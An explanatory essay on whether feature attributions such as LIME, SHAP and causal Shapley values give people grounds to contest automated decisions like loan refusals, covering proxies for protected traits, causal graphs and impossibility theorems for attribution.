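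Rodríguez worked this out by asking other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. Another man had his assessment redone with only that answer changed, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. A member of staff then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody fixed his score. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports that he won parole the following May despite the score. That article blames the secret weights for his failure to get the error corrected, but the longer account in Washington Monthly shows that he had largely overcome the secrecy and still had the same score at his next hearing.

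Nobody gave him an attribution, but one would probably have put question 19 near the top and saved him from having to find it himself. His evidence showed how the score moves when one answer changes, which is more than a contribution shows. Question 19 also asks for an evaluator's opinion. A bank can check whether a payment was late, but two evaluators could honestly disagree about whether someone "appears" to have disciplinary issues.

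Selbst and Barocas say explanations rarely reveal that a decision used inaccurate information, though they give no figures. If they are right, most people who want to contest a decision will need one of the other objections.

### A factor should not count

The best-known evidence that an attribution can expose an irrelevant factor comes from the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

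They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. After that, they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

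Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. Three independent evaluators judged that the number who mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Twelve students had already guessed the answer from the mistakes, and the group had training in this kind of flaw. Even so, the effect is large for such a small study.

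The students were judging a classifier, whereas the loan applicant wants to overturn one decision. A classifier that relies on snow can still label a wolf correctly, though for a bad reason. Similarly, an applicant who discovers that her lender counts something absurd has shown that its rule is hard to defend, but not that she would repay. She has a good reason to ask for a review, but the reviewer would still have to decide what her score should have been.

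Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, give an invented example that is closer to a personal challenge. A loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because of career breaks, and objects with evidence that her employer encouraged her to take them for training. They list LIME and SHAP among the explanations that could support such an objection. They add that an applicant whose breaks were parental leave would have a stronger case if she could see the rule itself, under which any break means that she has not been in continuous employment. From a score next to "career breaks", she can learn which factor to dispute but not how the lender used it.

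### A factor counts in an implausible direction

Sometimes a factor belongs in the decision but pushes it the wrong way. Selbst and Barocas describe how Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner, and received faster and more intensive treatment there. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the pattern was still dangerous because the plan was to treat low-risk patients outside hospital, which could have deprived people with asthma of the treatment that was keeping them alive.

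This is strong evidence that a reader with the right knowledge can catch a bad rule, but weaker evidence that attributions give people grounds to object. The model was made of readable rules, and researchers, rather than a patient contesting a decision, noticed the pattern.

Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would raise her chance of approval, though she would expect the opposite. Selbst and Barocas cite a real example from Winnie Taylor's 1980 writing on credit scoring. One lender gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, but only 27 to those who had been there for between one and a half and about three and a half years. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. An applicant with two years at her address could fairly have asked why she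 got 12 fewer points than someone who had just moved in.

She would first have had to know whether a longer residence helped or hurt her application. If the lender had told her only "length of residence", she would surely have assumed that she hadn't lived there long enough. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that notices to American borrowers may leave this information out.

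The sign of an attribution doesn't always show whether the model rewards or penalizes a feature. If the model penalizes late payments, the loan applicant's late payments still get a positive contribution whenever the reference person has more of them. If she read the plus sign as a reward, she would be objecting to a rule that doesn't exist. To object to the direction of the rule, she needs a slope, such as LIME can give for a numerical feature, rather than a share of the difference between her score and the reference person's.

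### Why decision makers like attributions

The argument for giving people explanations is more persuasive if organisations are willing to provide them. Lyons and colleagues studied submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework. Many submitters complained that trade secrecy leaves people with little information to base a challenge on, and some wanted new laws to limit that secrecy. Attributions seem to offer a way around this conflict between secrecy and explanation.

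Barocas and colleagues describe the appeal of explanations that name a few features and withhold the rest. Any attribution that a lender shortens to its main factors is an explanation of this kind. The lender can use as complex a model as it likes and generate the explanations automatically. It doesn't have to publish the model, which protects its trade secrets and makes it harder for applicants to game the system. The explanations also appear to satisfy the law.

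Attributions can reveal more about the model than they seem to. If the lender discloses that late payments of 0.5, compared with 0.1, contributed −0.08, a competitor can divide −0.08 by the difference of 0.4 and guess that the model subtracts 0.2 per unit. Barocas and colleagues warn that as firms offer more explanations, they eventually risk revealing the whole model. A lender that worries about this has a reason to send a short list without numbers, but a short list could have kept the applicant from getting her loan.

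Selbst and Barocas observe that feature scores work poorly when many features each contribute a little, because a full list overwhelms the reader and a shorter one is arbitrary. In an example they take from Taylor, an applicant falls one point short on a scorecard with eight factors, and the lender could truthfully name all eight as the reason. This problem is worst for models with a huge range of features, which are also the models organisations are most likely to want explained after the fact.

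### What the reader has to know

The applicant can dispute a false record using only what she knows about her own life, but she needs more than that to raise the other objections. Selbst and Barocas give three reasons why the snow example is so convincing: people can recognise snow, they know it isn't part of being a wolf, and they can explain how the mistake came about. An attribution would be harder to use if any of these conditions didn't hold.

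People do not always need expertise in machine learning to judge a model from its attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with a basic knowledge of religion to compare the atheism and Christianity classifier with a version trained without many of its misleading words. The original was more accurate on messages held back from training (94.0 percent against 88.6), but the cleaned version was more accurate on web pages from elsewhere (69.0 percent against 57.3). The workers were good at picking the version that would do better in the real world, whereas anyone relying on accuracy on the held-back messages would have picked the wrong one.

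In another experiment, workers read the explanations and crossed out words that they thought should not matter. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and repeated the process twice. Accuracy on the web pages improved. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, or just under eleven minutes for all three. The results are encouraging for the argument, but the workers were judging whether ordinary words have anything to do with religion, and few borrowers have an equally clear idea of what predicts default.

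Common sense is least helpful when a factor is odd but not absurd. Kim cites a study in which employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A rejected job applicant might well object to an employer that counted her browser against her. But an odd pattern can still be true, and people use machine learning in large part to find patterns they would not have thought of.

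Whether her objection succeeds then depends on who has to justify the factor. Kim would make it unlawful to rely on such a pattern if nobody could explain it and the model also disadvantaged a legally protected group. The snow and asthma examples rest on the assumption that people will notice obvious flaws and that the model may keep using every other factor, so an objection based only on a factor being strange would fail.

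People also invent explanations too easily. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing about the snow experiment they disagreed over which animal had been in the snow, and had to look it up. The story would have convinced them just as well with the animals swapped. An applicant who finds a factor implausible may be right, but a lender can nearly always come up with a reason it makes sense.

### Whether the scores are good enough

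All of this assumes the attribution describes the model correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew in advance which words LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90 percent of them. The test did not measure whether LIME got the direction or size of each word's effect right. Lenders would also want to use LIME on much more complicated models.

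Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that lawmakers who want transparency should not rely on such methods at all, and call them "fool's gold". They prefer models that people can interpret directly, and accept that these will sometimes be less accurate. The asthma case supports their view more than it supports attributions, because a readable model revealed the pattern.

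Even an exact attribution can mislead a reviewer about whether an error mattered. Both approved applicants have late payments of 0.1, so the −0.08 measures the effect of going from 0.1 to 0.5, but the refused applicant's true value is 0. A reviewer who tried to undo the error by adding 0.08 to her score of 0.29 would get 0.37 and uphold the refusal. If the lender ran the model again with her true value, she would score 0.39 and get the loan.

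## The case that attributions must be tied to causes

When the lender compares the applicant with one approved person, that person's values fill in for every feature the calculation leaves out. SHAP software usually compares her with a large sample instead, so someone has to choose whose values to use. At the step that uses only her income, for example, the software could fill in late payments from everyone in the sample or only from people who earn what she earns. If people on lower incomes tend to pay late more often, the two options give different averages, so income's contribution depends on the choice.

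Some researchers conclude that a feature's contribution is ambiguous until someone states which features cause which. On this view, an applicant who lacks that information might dispute a factor that the model ignored, or overlook one that is a proxy for her race.

### Two ways to leave out a feature

The calculation needs a value v(S) for every set S of features that it treats as present. The conditional value is the output to expect from people who share the applicant's values on those features:

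v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional value is the average output when someone sets those features to her values and draws all the others from the whole population:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here E means an average, x_S is her values for the features in S, and X_rest is a randomly chosen person's values for the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions give the same value only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value, but their first shortcut calculates the interventional one.

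Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example to show how much attributions can differ. A model outputs the value of feature x1 and ignores a second feature, x2, which is an exact copy of x1. Half the population has 0 on both features and half has 1 on both, so the average output is 0.5. A person with 0 on both gets an output of 0, so the two features' contributions must add up to −0.5.

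Setting x1 to 0 lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0, and setting x2 never changes it, so the interventional contributions are −0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. The conditional contributions are different because if x2 is 0, x1 must be 0 too. The expected output therefore falls to 0 as soon as either feature is known, so whichever feature is learned first gets −0.5 and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets −0.25.

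Suppose this person thinks that x2 shouldn't be used in the decision. She would learn from the interventional result that the model doesn't use it, and she would drop the objection. The conditional result would suggest that x2 accounts for half of her low score. But if she objected and the decision maker removed x2, nobody's score would change.

### Proxies for a protected trait

The conditional result looks better if x2 is a proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about a trait the decision maker may not use, such as race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. It distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features jointly linked to the trait. Institutions look for variables that correlate strongly with a prohibited trait and often sort them into green, yellow and red lists.

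Say x2 is the person's neighbourhood, which tracks her race, and x1 is something that sounds harmless. The lender can truthfully cite the interventional 0 as evidence that its model ignores neighbourhoods. But since x1 is an exact copy of x2, the model sorts people just as it would if it used their neighbourhoods directly. A conditional contribution of −0.25 would alert her to this, but it wouldn't show her which feature the model uses. A model that output x2 and ignored x1 would give each real person the same score as the lender's model does, with the same conditional contributions.

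In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health records from 25,535 Americans to train a linear model to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI had no interventional importance, but it had conditional importance because it correlates with the features the model used. The researchers suggest that conditional values could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive trait its developers deliberately excluded, but concede that an ordinary check of correlations could also find proxies for that trait.

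Conditional contributions are an unreliable measure of how much a trait counts, because they depend on which other features the explanation covers. In the small example, x2 gets −0.25 when the explanation covers two features. If it also covered a third exact copy, each would get about −0.167. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that two fairness audits of what is effectively one model can give different figures because one counts a redundant copy of a sensitive feature. A lender could make a trait look less important by having the explanation also cover features that track it.

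Interventional values have a related weakness when a model could rely on either of two correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who finds that ZIP code is a model's third most important feature. Retraining with a different random seed might move ZIP code to eighth place and income to third. For strongly correlated features of similar importance, the paper compares auditing a single model to flipping a coin, and recommends averaging over many retrained models. This advice suits a regulator who wants to know what models a lender's training procedure tends to produce. But an applicant is contesting the decision of the one model that refused her, and if that model relies on her ZIP code, it doesn't help her that a retrained model might not.

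### The defence of interventional values

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional definition is a mistake. They distinguish facts about a person from the numbers someone enters into the model. A person's income and late payments may be connected in complicated ways, but anyone can enter a different income and leave late payments unchanged. Because setting one input doesn't affect the others, they argue, the others should be averaged over the whole population. This requires no causal knowledge except that a model's inputs cause its output, which nobody disputes. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was correct, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional value more accurately made it worse.

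They support this with experiments on linear models, in which the interventional values came closer to the true contributions. But they define a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. For a linear model this is exactly the interventional value, so the experiments don't test the definition.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on real loan data from LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by contribution, using both interventional and conditional attributions, and replaced up to ten features, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. As they explain, for a linear model this ranking starts with the features whose replacement changes the output most, so it was almost certain to do better on this test. For finding which genes determine a simulated drug response,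 the conditional ranking did better with one common type of model. They conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose, and that someone refused a loan needs an explanation of the bank's model.

Software developers have largely sided with Janzing and colleagues. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP calculate interventional values by default, but describes the choice between interventional and conditional values as "not a settled matter".

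Their argument concerns a feature's effect on the model's output, not on the real outcome. The two effects can differ, as when a debt collector's calls predict default without causing it. An effect can also run partly through the world and partly through the model. Losing her job could lower an applicant's score even if the model has no feature for employment, because her income would fall. Interventional values cannot capture this effect because they treat income as independent of everything that affects it.

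### People who could not exist

The usual objection to Janzing and colleagues' method is that it evaluates the model on combinations of features that no real person could have. In the small example, setting x2 to 0 and drawing x1 from the population produces the pair x1 = 1, x2 = 0 half the time, although nobody has that pair. In a lender's files, it could produce a nineteen-year-old with twenty years of credit history. Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about such inputs from its training data, so its outputs for them, which the attributions depend on, need not be relevant to a real applicant.

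In the small example, suppose the model multiplies x1 by x2 instead of returning x1. Every real person gets the same score as before, because 0 × 0 is 0 and 1 × 1 is 1, so the two models differ only in how they score people who don't exist. But the interventional contributions for the person with two zeros change from −0.5 and 0 to −0.25 and −0.25. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this sensitivity to build models that discriminate among real people but look fair in the explanation.

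*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats impossible inputs, such as teenage grandmothers, as less of a problem. Someone who wants to reconstruct a model's boundary between approval and refusal may not care whether every test case could occur, and regulators may want to know how a deployed model handles strange inputs.

How a model scores impossible records also matters in a dispute, because clerical errors can create them. If a stranger's twenty-year-old account ends up in a nineteen-year-old's file, the lender's model will score a kind of record it never saw in training, and the result matters a great deal to that applicant. But for people with ordinary files, attributions still depend on cases that have nothing to do with them.

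### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, try to avoid both problems by including the connections between features. Their method needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The value of a set of features becomes

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where "do" means changing those features in the world and letting the consequences spread along the arrows. If income affects late payments, setting a low income changes the late payments the calculation expects. Setting late payments leaves the expected income alone, because effects don't run backwards. Each contribution then splits into a direct effect on the model's output and an indirect one through other features.

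*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps the conditional value but drops the rule that interchangeable features must get equal contributions. To trace a prediction to its root causes, it averages only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects.

Applied to the small example, the methods give these contributions for x1 and x2:

| What connects the features | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
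|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | −0.5, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.5 |
| x1 causes x2 | −0.5, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.5, 0 | −0.5, 0 |
| Something else causes both | −0.5, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.5, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |

Every row uses the same model, person and data, yet the share of the shortfall attributed to x2, which the model ignores, ranges from none to all. Heskes and colleagues consider the asymmetric result in the last row wrong, because changing x2 would not change x1 if something else caused both.

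Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. A model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, when the temperature was about 13 degrees on both days. Interventional values explained the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and the causal values reflected this by also crediting the season. Asymmetric values credited the season with most of the effect. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal result because it fits theories of how people judge causes. They did not test it on anyone, and say that user studies are needed.

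For complaints about discrimination, the choice of order also involves a judgment about fairness, because a causal graph doesn't show whether a factor is permitted. *Asymmetric Shapley values* gives the example of a college whose male and female applicants apply to different departments, some of them harder to get into. If the college may admit students by department, gender should get credit only for differences that department doesn't explain. The method therefore puts department before gender, although gender comes first as a cause. In the first row of the table, treating x1 as a permitted factor in this way would change the share of x2 from −0.5 to 0.

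Asymmetric values can also be unstable. Heskes and colleagues describe a model whose output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets a contribution of one quarter. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength between the features changes the contributions to 0 and one half. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) find several more cases in which dropping the symmetry rule gives counter-intuitive results, and argue that some of these results are incorrect for tracing a root cause.

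### When a sign looks absurd

Causal knowledge is particularly useful when a feature seems to count in the wrong direction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their model, the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. For a reading of 130, these figures imply a 99 percent chance of diabetes if C was 20, but only about 21 percent if C was 60. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so it leaves less reason to suspect the disease.

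Shapley values based on observed data therefore give carbohydrates a negative contribution to the risk of diabetes. A patient could easily conclude that big breakfasts protect against the disease. Statisticians call the glucose reading a collider because it has two causes. Once we know a collider's value, we can learn about one cause from the other, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley ("cc" for "causal context"), observes the feature under study but sets the others by intervention. If someone had fixed the patient's glucose at 130, the reading would carry no information about diabetes, and breakfast could not explain it. Carbohydrates therefore get a contribution of zero, and glucose gets credit for the information it provides once breakfast is taken into account. In another artificial example, ordinary Shapley values suggest that a high BMI lowers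 the risk of diabetes, while cc-Shapley gives the expected sign.

This complicates the objection that a factor counts in an implausible direction. Imagine a credit model that uses an applicant's debt and her debt-to-income ratio, but not her income. At a fixed ratio, more debt means more income, so the model may raise her score for owing more. She could reasonably find this absurd, but the lender could reasonably defend it on those grounds. The numbers alone don't show whether an odd sign has an explanation like this one or is a real fault, as in the asthma model, which would have sent patients home because of a misleading pattern.

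cc-Shapley's formula uses the real outcome where other methods use the model's output, so it doesn't describe the decision maker's model. In the example, carbohydrates score zero even though any accurate model would use them. Martin and Haufe point out that the earlier causal Shapley values, which do explain the model, still give carbohydrates a negative contribution here. So the applicant would need an interventional attribution to find out how the model used her debt, and something like cc-Shapley to find out whether the sign of that attribution makes sense. She would also need a small feature set, because cc-Shapley requires new models for every feature in every combination of the others.

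### Crediting the arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, divide the output among the graph's edges, or arrows, before giving each feature its share. Suppose a lender's model uses both job loss and income, and job loss lowers income. One arrow runs from job loss to income, and each feature has its own arrow to the score. Their method, DAG-SHAP, adds the arrows one at a time in orders the graph allows. Job loss gets credit for the drop in income it caused, and income gets credit only for the part that job loss doesn't account for.

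They argue that every earlier method gets one side of this wrong. Interventional values miss the indirect effect of job loss. Conditional values let income influence the estimate of whether she lost her job, although the cause runs the other way. Asymmetric values always place job loss before income, so job loss can't get credit for effects that the two produce only in combination. They present DAG-SHAP as the only method that meets four conditions based on these complaints. As with Shapley's original theorem, that is a reason to use the method only if the reader accepts the conditions, and here the reader also has to accept the graph.

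### What a zero score means

A lender accused of using a forbidden factor will want to show that its score is zero. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, set out what such a zero could mean, without trying to pick one correct definition. Their definitions disagree even in the small example. Suppose that the model is perfectly accurate, so that the real outcome also equals x1:

| What a zero would mean | x1 | x2 |
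|---|---|---|
| Changing only this input never changes the output | Not zero | Zero |
| On its own, the feature carries no information about the outcome | Not zero | Not zero |
| The feature adds no information to the other one | Zero | Zero |
| The best model without it predicts just as well | Zero | Zero |
| Changing the feature in the world would not change the outcome | Depends on the graph | Depends on the graph |

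On the third and fourth definitions both features score zero, because either can replace the other, even though x1 alone determines the person's score. (Raskutti and colleagues call the third definition "conditional", but it is not the same as a conditional Shapley value, which was −0.25 for each feature.)

They also match the definitions to standards of fairness. Demographic parity requires scores to be statistically independent of a protected trait, and applies the second definition to that trait. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing the trait would not change the prediction, and applies the last definition. Their test for a proxy uses the third definition, and checks whether a feature adds information about the trait beyond what the other features reveal. Awkwardly, if x1 and x2 are both exact copies of the trait, neither counts as a proxy, because neither adds information to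 the other.

Some of these definitions coincide under certain conditions. In a randomised experiment, for instance, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome also has no effect on it. But applicants' incomes are not assigned at random, so an applicant who receives an attribution of zero needs to know which definition the lender used before she drops her objection.

### Checking attributions against measured effects

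Researchers can change the internal parts of a neural network directly, so they can compare attributions for those parts with real causal effects without assuming a causal graph. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Their features are pieces of information inside the model, not inputs to it. They obtained 32,768 of them from one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate signals.

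They then trained two classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to explain the classifiers' outputs. To measure causal effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each of 116 features in the language model itself and recorded how its relative scores for the words "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

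For the neural-network classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP's ranking correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.28, and the signs of its attributions did not reliably match the direction of those effects. In a separate test, the researchers either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. SHAP was fairly good at picking out the internal features that changed after an addition (0.792, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but barely better than guessing after a deletion (0.520).

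These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look. SHAP explained the classifiers, but the interventions tested the language model, and the two may rely on different features. Another reason for the poor match in direction is that the researchers averaged SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, this average is a feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in a background sample from the same dataset. That difference is small, so its sign is largely due to chance. The classifier's own weights matched the direction of the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.41, and SHAP values for single sentences also matched better than the averaged ones.

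The experiment undermines the argument, which a lender might make, that agreement between methods confirms their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients agreed on every comparison in the loan example, but they share much of their arithmetic, so they can agree and still be wrong about causes.

### Who would draw the graph

Heskes and colleagues' method requires at least a rough causal order of the features, and a judgment about whether features at the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause. Martin and Haufe expect that a valid graph will often need expert knowledge. In a dispute over a loan, the lender has the data, can pay the experts, and would have a motive to choose a graph that suits it. Suppose x2 in the small example is a protected trait and the lender uses causal Shapley values. If the lender claims that something else causes both features, x2's attribution changes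 from −0.25 to 0. To dispute that claim, the applicant would have to argue about how incomes and debts arise across a whole population.

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn the graph from data instead of relying on experts. They use an established algorithm that starts with a link between every pair of features, removes the links that statistical tests show to be unnecessary, and then works out the direction of as many of the rest as it can. But the data often fit several graphs equally well. For example, all three rows in the table of causal contributions describe the same data, so no algorithm could choose between them from the data alone.

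*Causal SHAP* is also a poor choice for contesting decisions because it gives a contribution of zero to any factor with no causal path to the real outcome. If the lender's model had refused someone because of a debt collector's calls, the explanation would leave out the factor she should object to.

Deciding what counts as a proxy raises the same problem. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines proxies relative to background knowledge, and proves that a protected trait has no proxies if it doesn't appear in that knowledge. Whoever writes the background knowledge could therefore determine the outcome of a complaint before anyone examines the model.

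Parts of a graph would be easy to agree on, since late payments can't change anyone's age and events in March can't cause events in January. The arrows that matter most to a discrimination complaint, such as those from race or sex to income, are much harder to agree on, and a court would still have to decide which of them a lender may rely on.

The loan applicant doesn't need a causal graph to dispute late payments that belong to a stranger, and using one could even mislead her. If low income usually leads to late payments, a causal method would shift some of the attribution for the late payments to her income. In her case they come from a clerical error, which no graph of the population would include. An interventional attribution assigns the full −0.08 to the late payments, the entry in her file that is wrong.

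If her complaint were about a proxy, she could reasonably ask the lender to disclose its causal graph and repeat the calculation with other plausible graphs. She would learn whether her complaint depends on the choice of graph, though not which graph is right. If the trait's share stayed near zero in all of them, she would have little reason to hire her own expert. If it moved from 0 to −0.5, a reviewer would have to consider evidence about the world as well as about the model.

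## The case that attributions cannot show how a model would respond

The lender's first account gives income a contribution of −0.132. The applicant might infer, correctly for this lender's formula, that earning more would raise her score. But a real applicant has only the attributions to go on when predicting how the model would respond to a change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim prove that if those attributions come from SHAP, integrated gradients or a similar method, she may do no better than guessing.

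This matters for contesting a decision as well as for recourse, because an objection to an error or a factor is much stronger if she can show that changing it would change her score.

### Guessing as the standard

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that a small rise in income would raise her score, and the alternative that the rise would lower her score. She looks at the attributions and chooses between the two hypotheses by any rule she likes, including one that involves tossing a coin. She may know her own features and the reference, but she knows only the general type of model the lender uses.

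Two probabilities measure how good her rule is. Specificity is the chance that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the model on which her rule does worst. If she ignores the attributions and tosses a coin, both are 0.5. If she always rejects, specificity is 0 and sensitivity is 1. Every rule that ignores the attributions gives two numbers that add up to 1, and the theorem is that no rule can beat this:

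specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The argument applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, but the linearity condition is narrower than Shapley's. Here, linearity requires only that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution equals what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with interventional values meet both conditions. SHAP with conditional values does not, since it can give −0.25 to a feature that the model ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for the conditional version but have not proved one.

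### Three lenders who look only at income

We can illustrate the idea behind the proof with three other hypothetical lenders, who score applicants on income alone. The table gives some of their scores, and straight lines between those points give the rest. The applicant's income is 0.5, and the reference is the first approved applicant, whose income is 0.8.

| Income | 0.4 | 0.5 (applicant) | 0.6 | 0.8 (reference) | Contribution of income |
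|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Lender B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Lender C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | +0.15 |

With only one feature, completeness requires income's contribution to equal the whole difference between the two scores, so it is −0.15 for both A and B. But if the applicant's income rose to 0.6, her score would rise by 0.05 at A and fall by 0.05 at B. Lenders A and C would treat her identically at any income from 0.4 to 0.6, yet their attributions have opposite signs.

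Lender B's dip may look contrived, but the old scorecard that Winnie Taylor described had one for length of residence.

The general proof works the same way:

1. Fix how the model behaves near the applicant, in whatever way you like.
2. Outside that neighbourhood, attach a straight line and tilt it. This changes the average output for the reference but nothing near the applicant, so completeness forces her contribution to change too. The right tilt produces any contribution at all.
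3. Do this once for a model that rises near her and once for a model that falls, and choose the tilts so that both give a contribution of zero. If there are other features, linearity allows them to contribute zero as well.
4. Apply her rule to both models. It receives the same numbers each time, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, say 0.7. Its sensitivity is then at most 0.7 and its specificity at most 0.3.

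The proof requires part of the reference to lie outside the neighbourhood. When the reference is the training data, one record outside the neighbourhood is enough. The possible models must also include ones that bend as B and C do, which linear models can't. Large enough neural networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, can reproduce any function made of connected straight pieces, so they can bend this way. Boosted trees, which many lenders now use, produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. But a tree could reproduce every score in the table, and SHAP would then give the same three contributions.

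Asking about a smaller change in income doesn't help, because the reference is still far away. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient, which uses no reference, can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood, while SHAP and integrated gradients may still do no better than chance. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) illustrates the same problem with plots of simple two-feature functions. A bump near the reference changes the integrated gradients of points far from the bump, an effect the paper calls "shadows".

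*VARSHAP* (2025) accepts this diagnosis and proposes replacing SHAP with a score based on how much the output varies near the case. That should remove the false difference between lenders A and C. But a score based on variance alone could not distinguish A from B, because their outputs vary equally around the applicant but in opposite directions.

### Whether the worst case is typical

Bilodeau and colleagues present a result about averages and experiments on trained networks. Both answer the objection that nobody trains a credit model to fool its applicants, so a method could fail on a few strange models and still work on nearly every model a lender would use.

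The result about averages concerns one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, and under a condition on the reference, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the values in the reference population average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the contribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs are then opposite whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time.

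Someone who ignored the attribution and always answered that the output would fall would be right 69 percent of the time, so being right 70 percent of the time with the attribution is little improvement.

The 2022 experiments used small networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds and tested the explanations on 20 cases. To find the right answers, they ran the networks while moving one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and holding the others fixed. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction would give a higher output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

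SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case, did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to chance. The researchers suggest that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, so the slope at one point better predicts the model's output for similar cases.

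The results on direction are weaker evidence against attributions than they seem, because they depend on one way of interpreting the attributions. The researchers treated a larger positive contribution as stronger evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But SHAP compared each case with the training data, so a person with a below-average income could get a negative contribution from income even if earning more would help. Dividing the contribution by the difference between the feature's value and the value it is compared with would account for this. Integrated gradients generally did better when the reference had the lowest value of every feature, as expected if this interpretation caused some of the errors.

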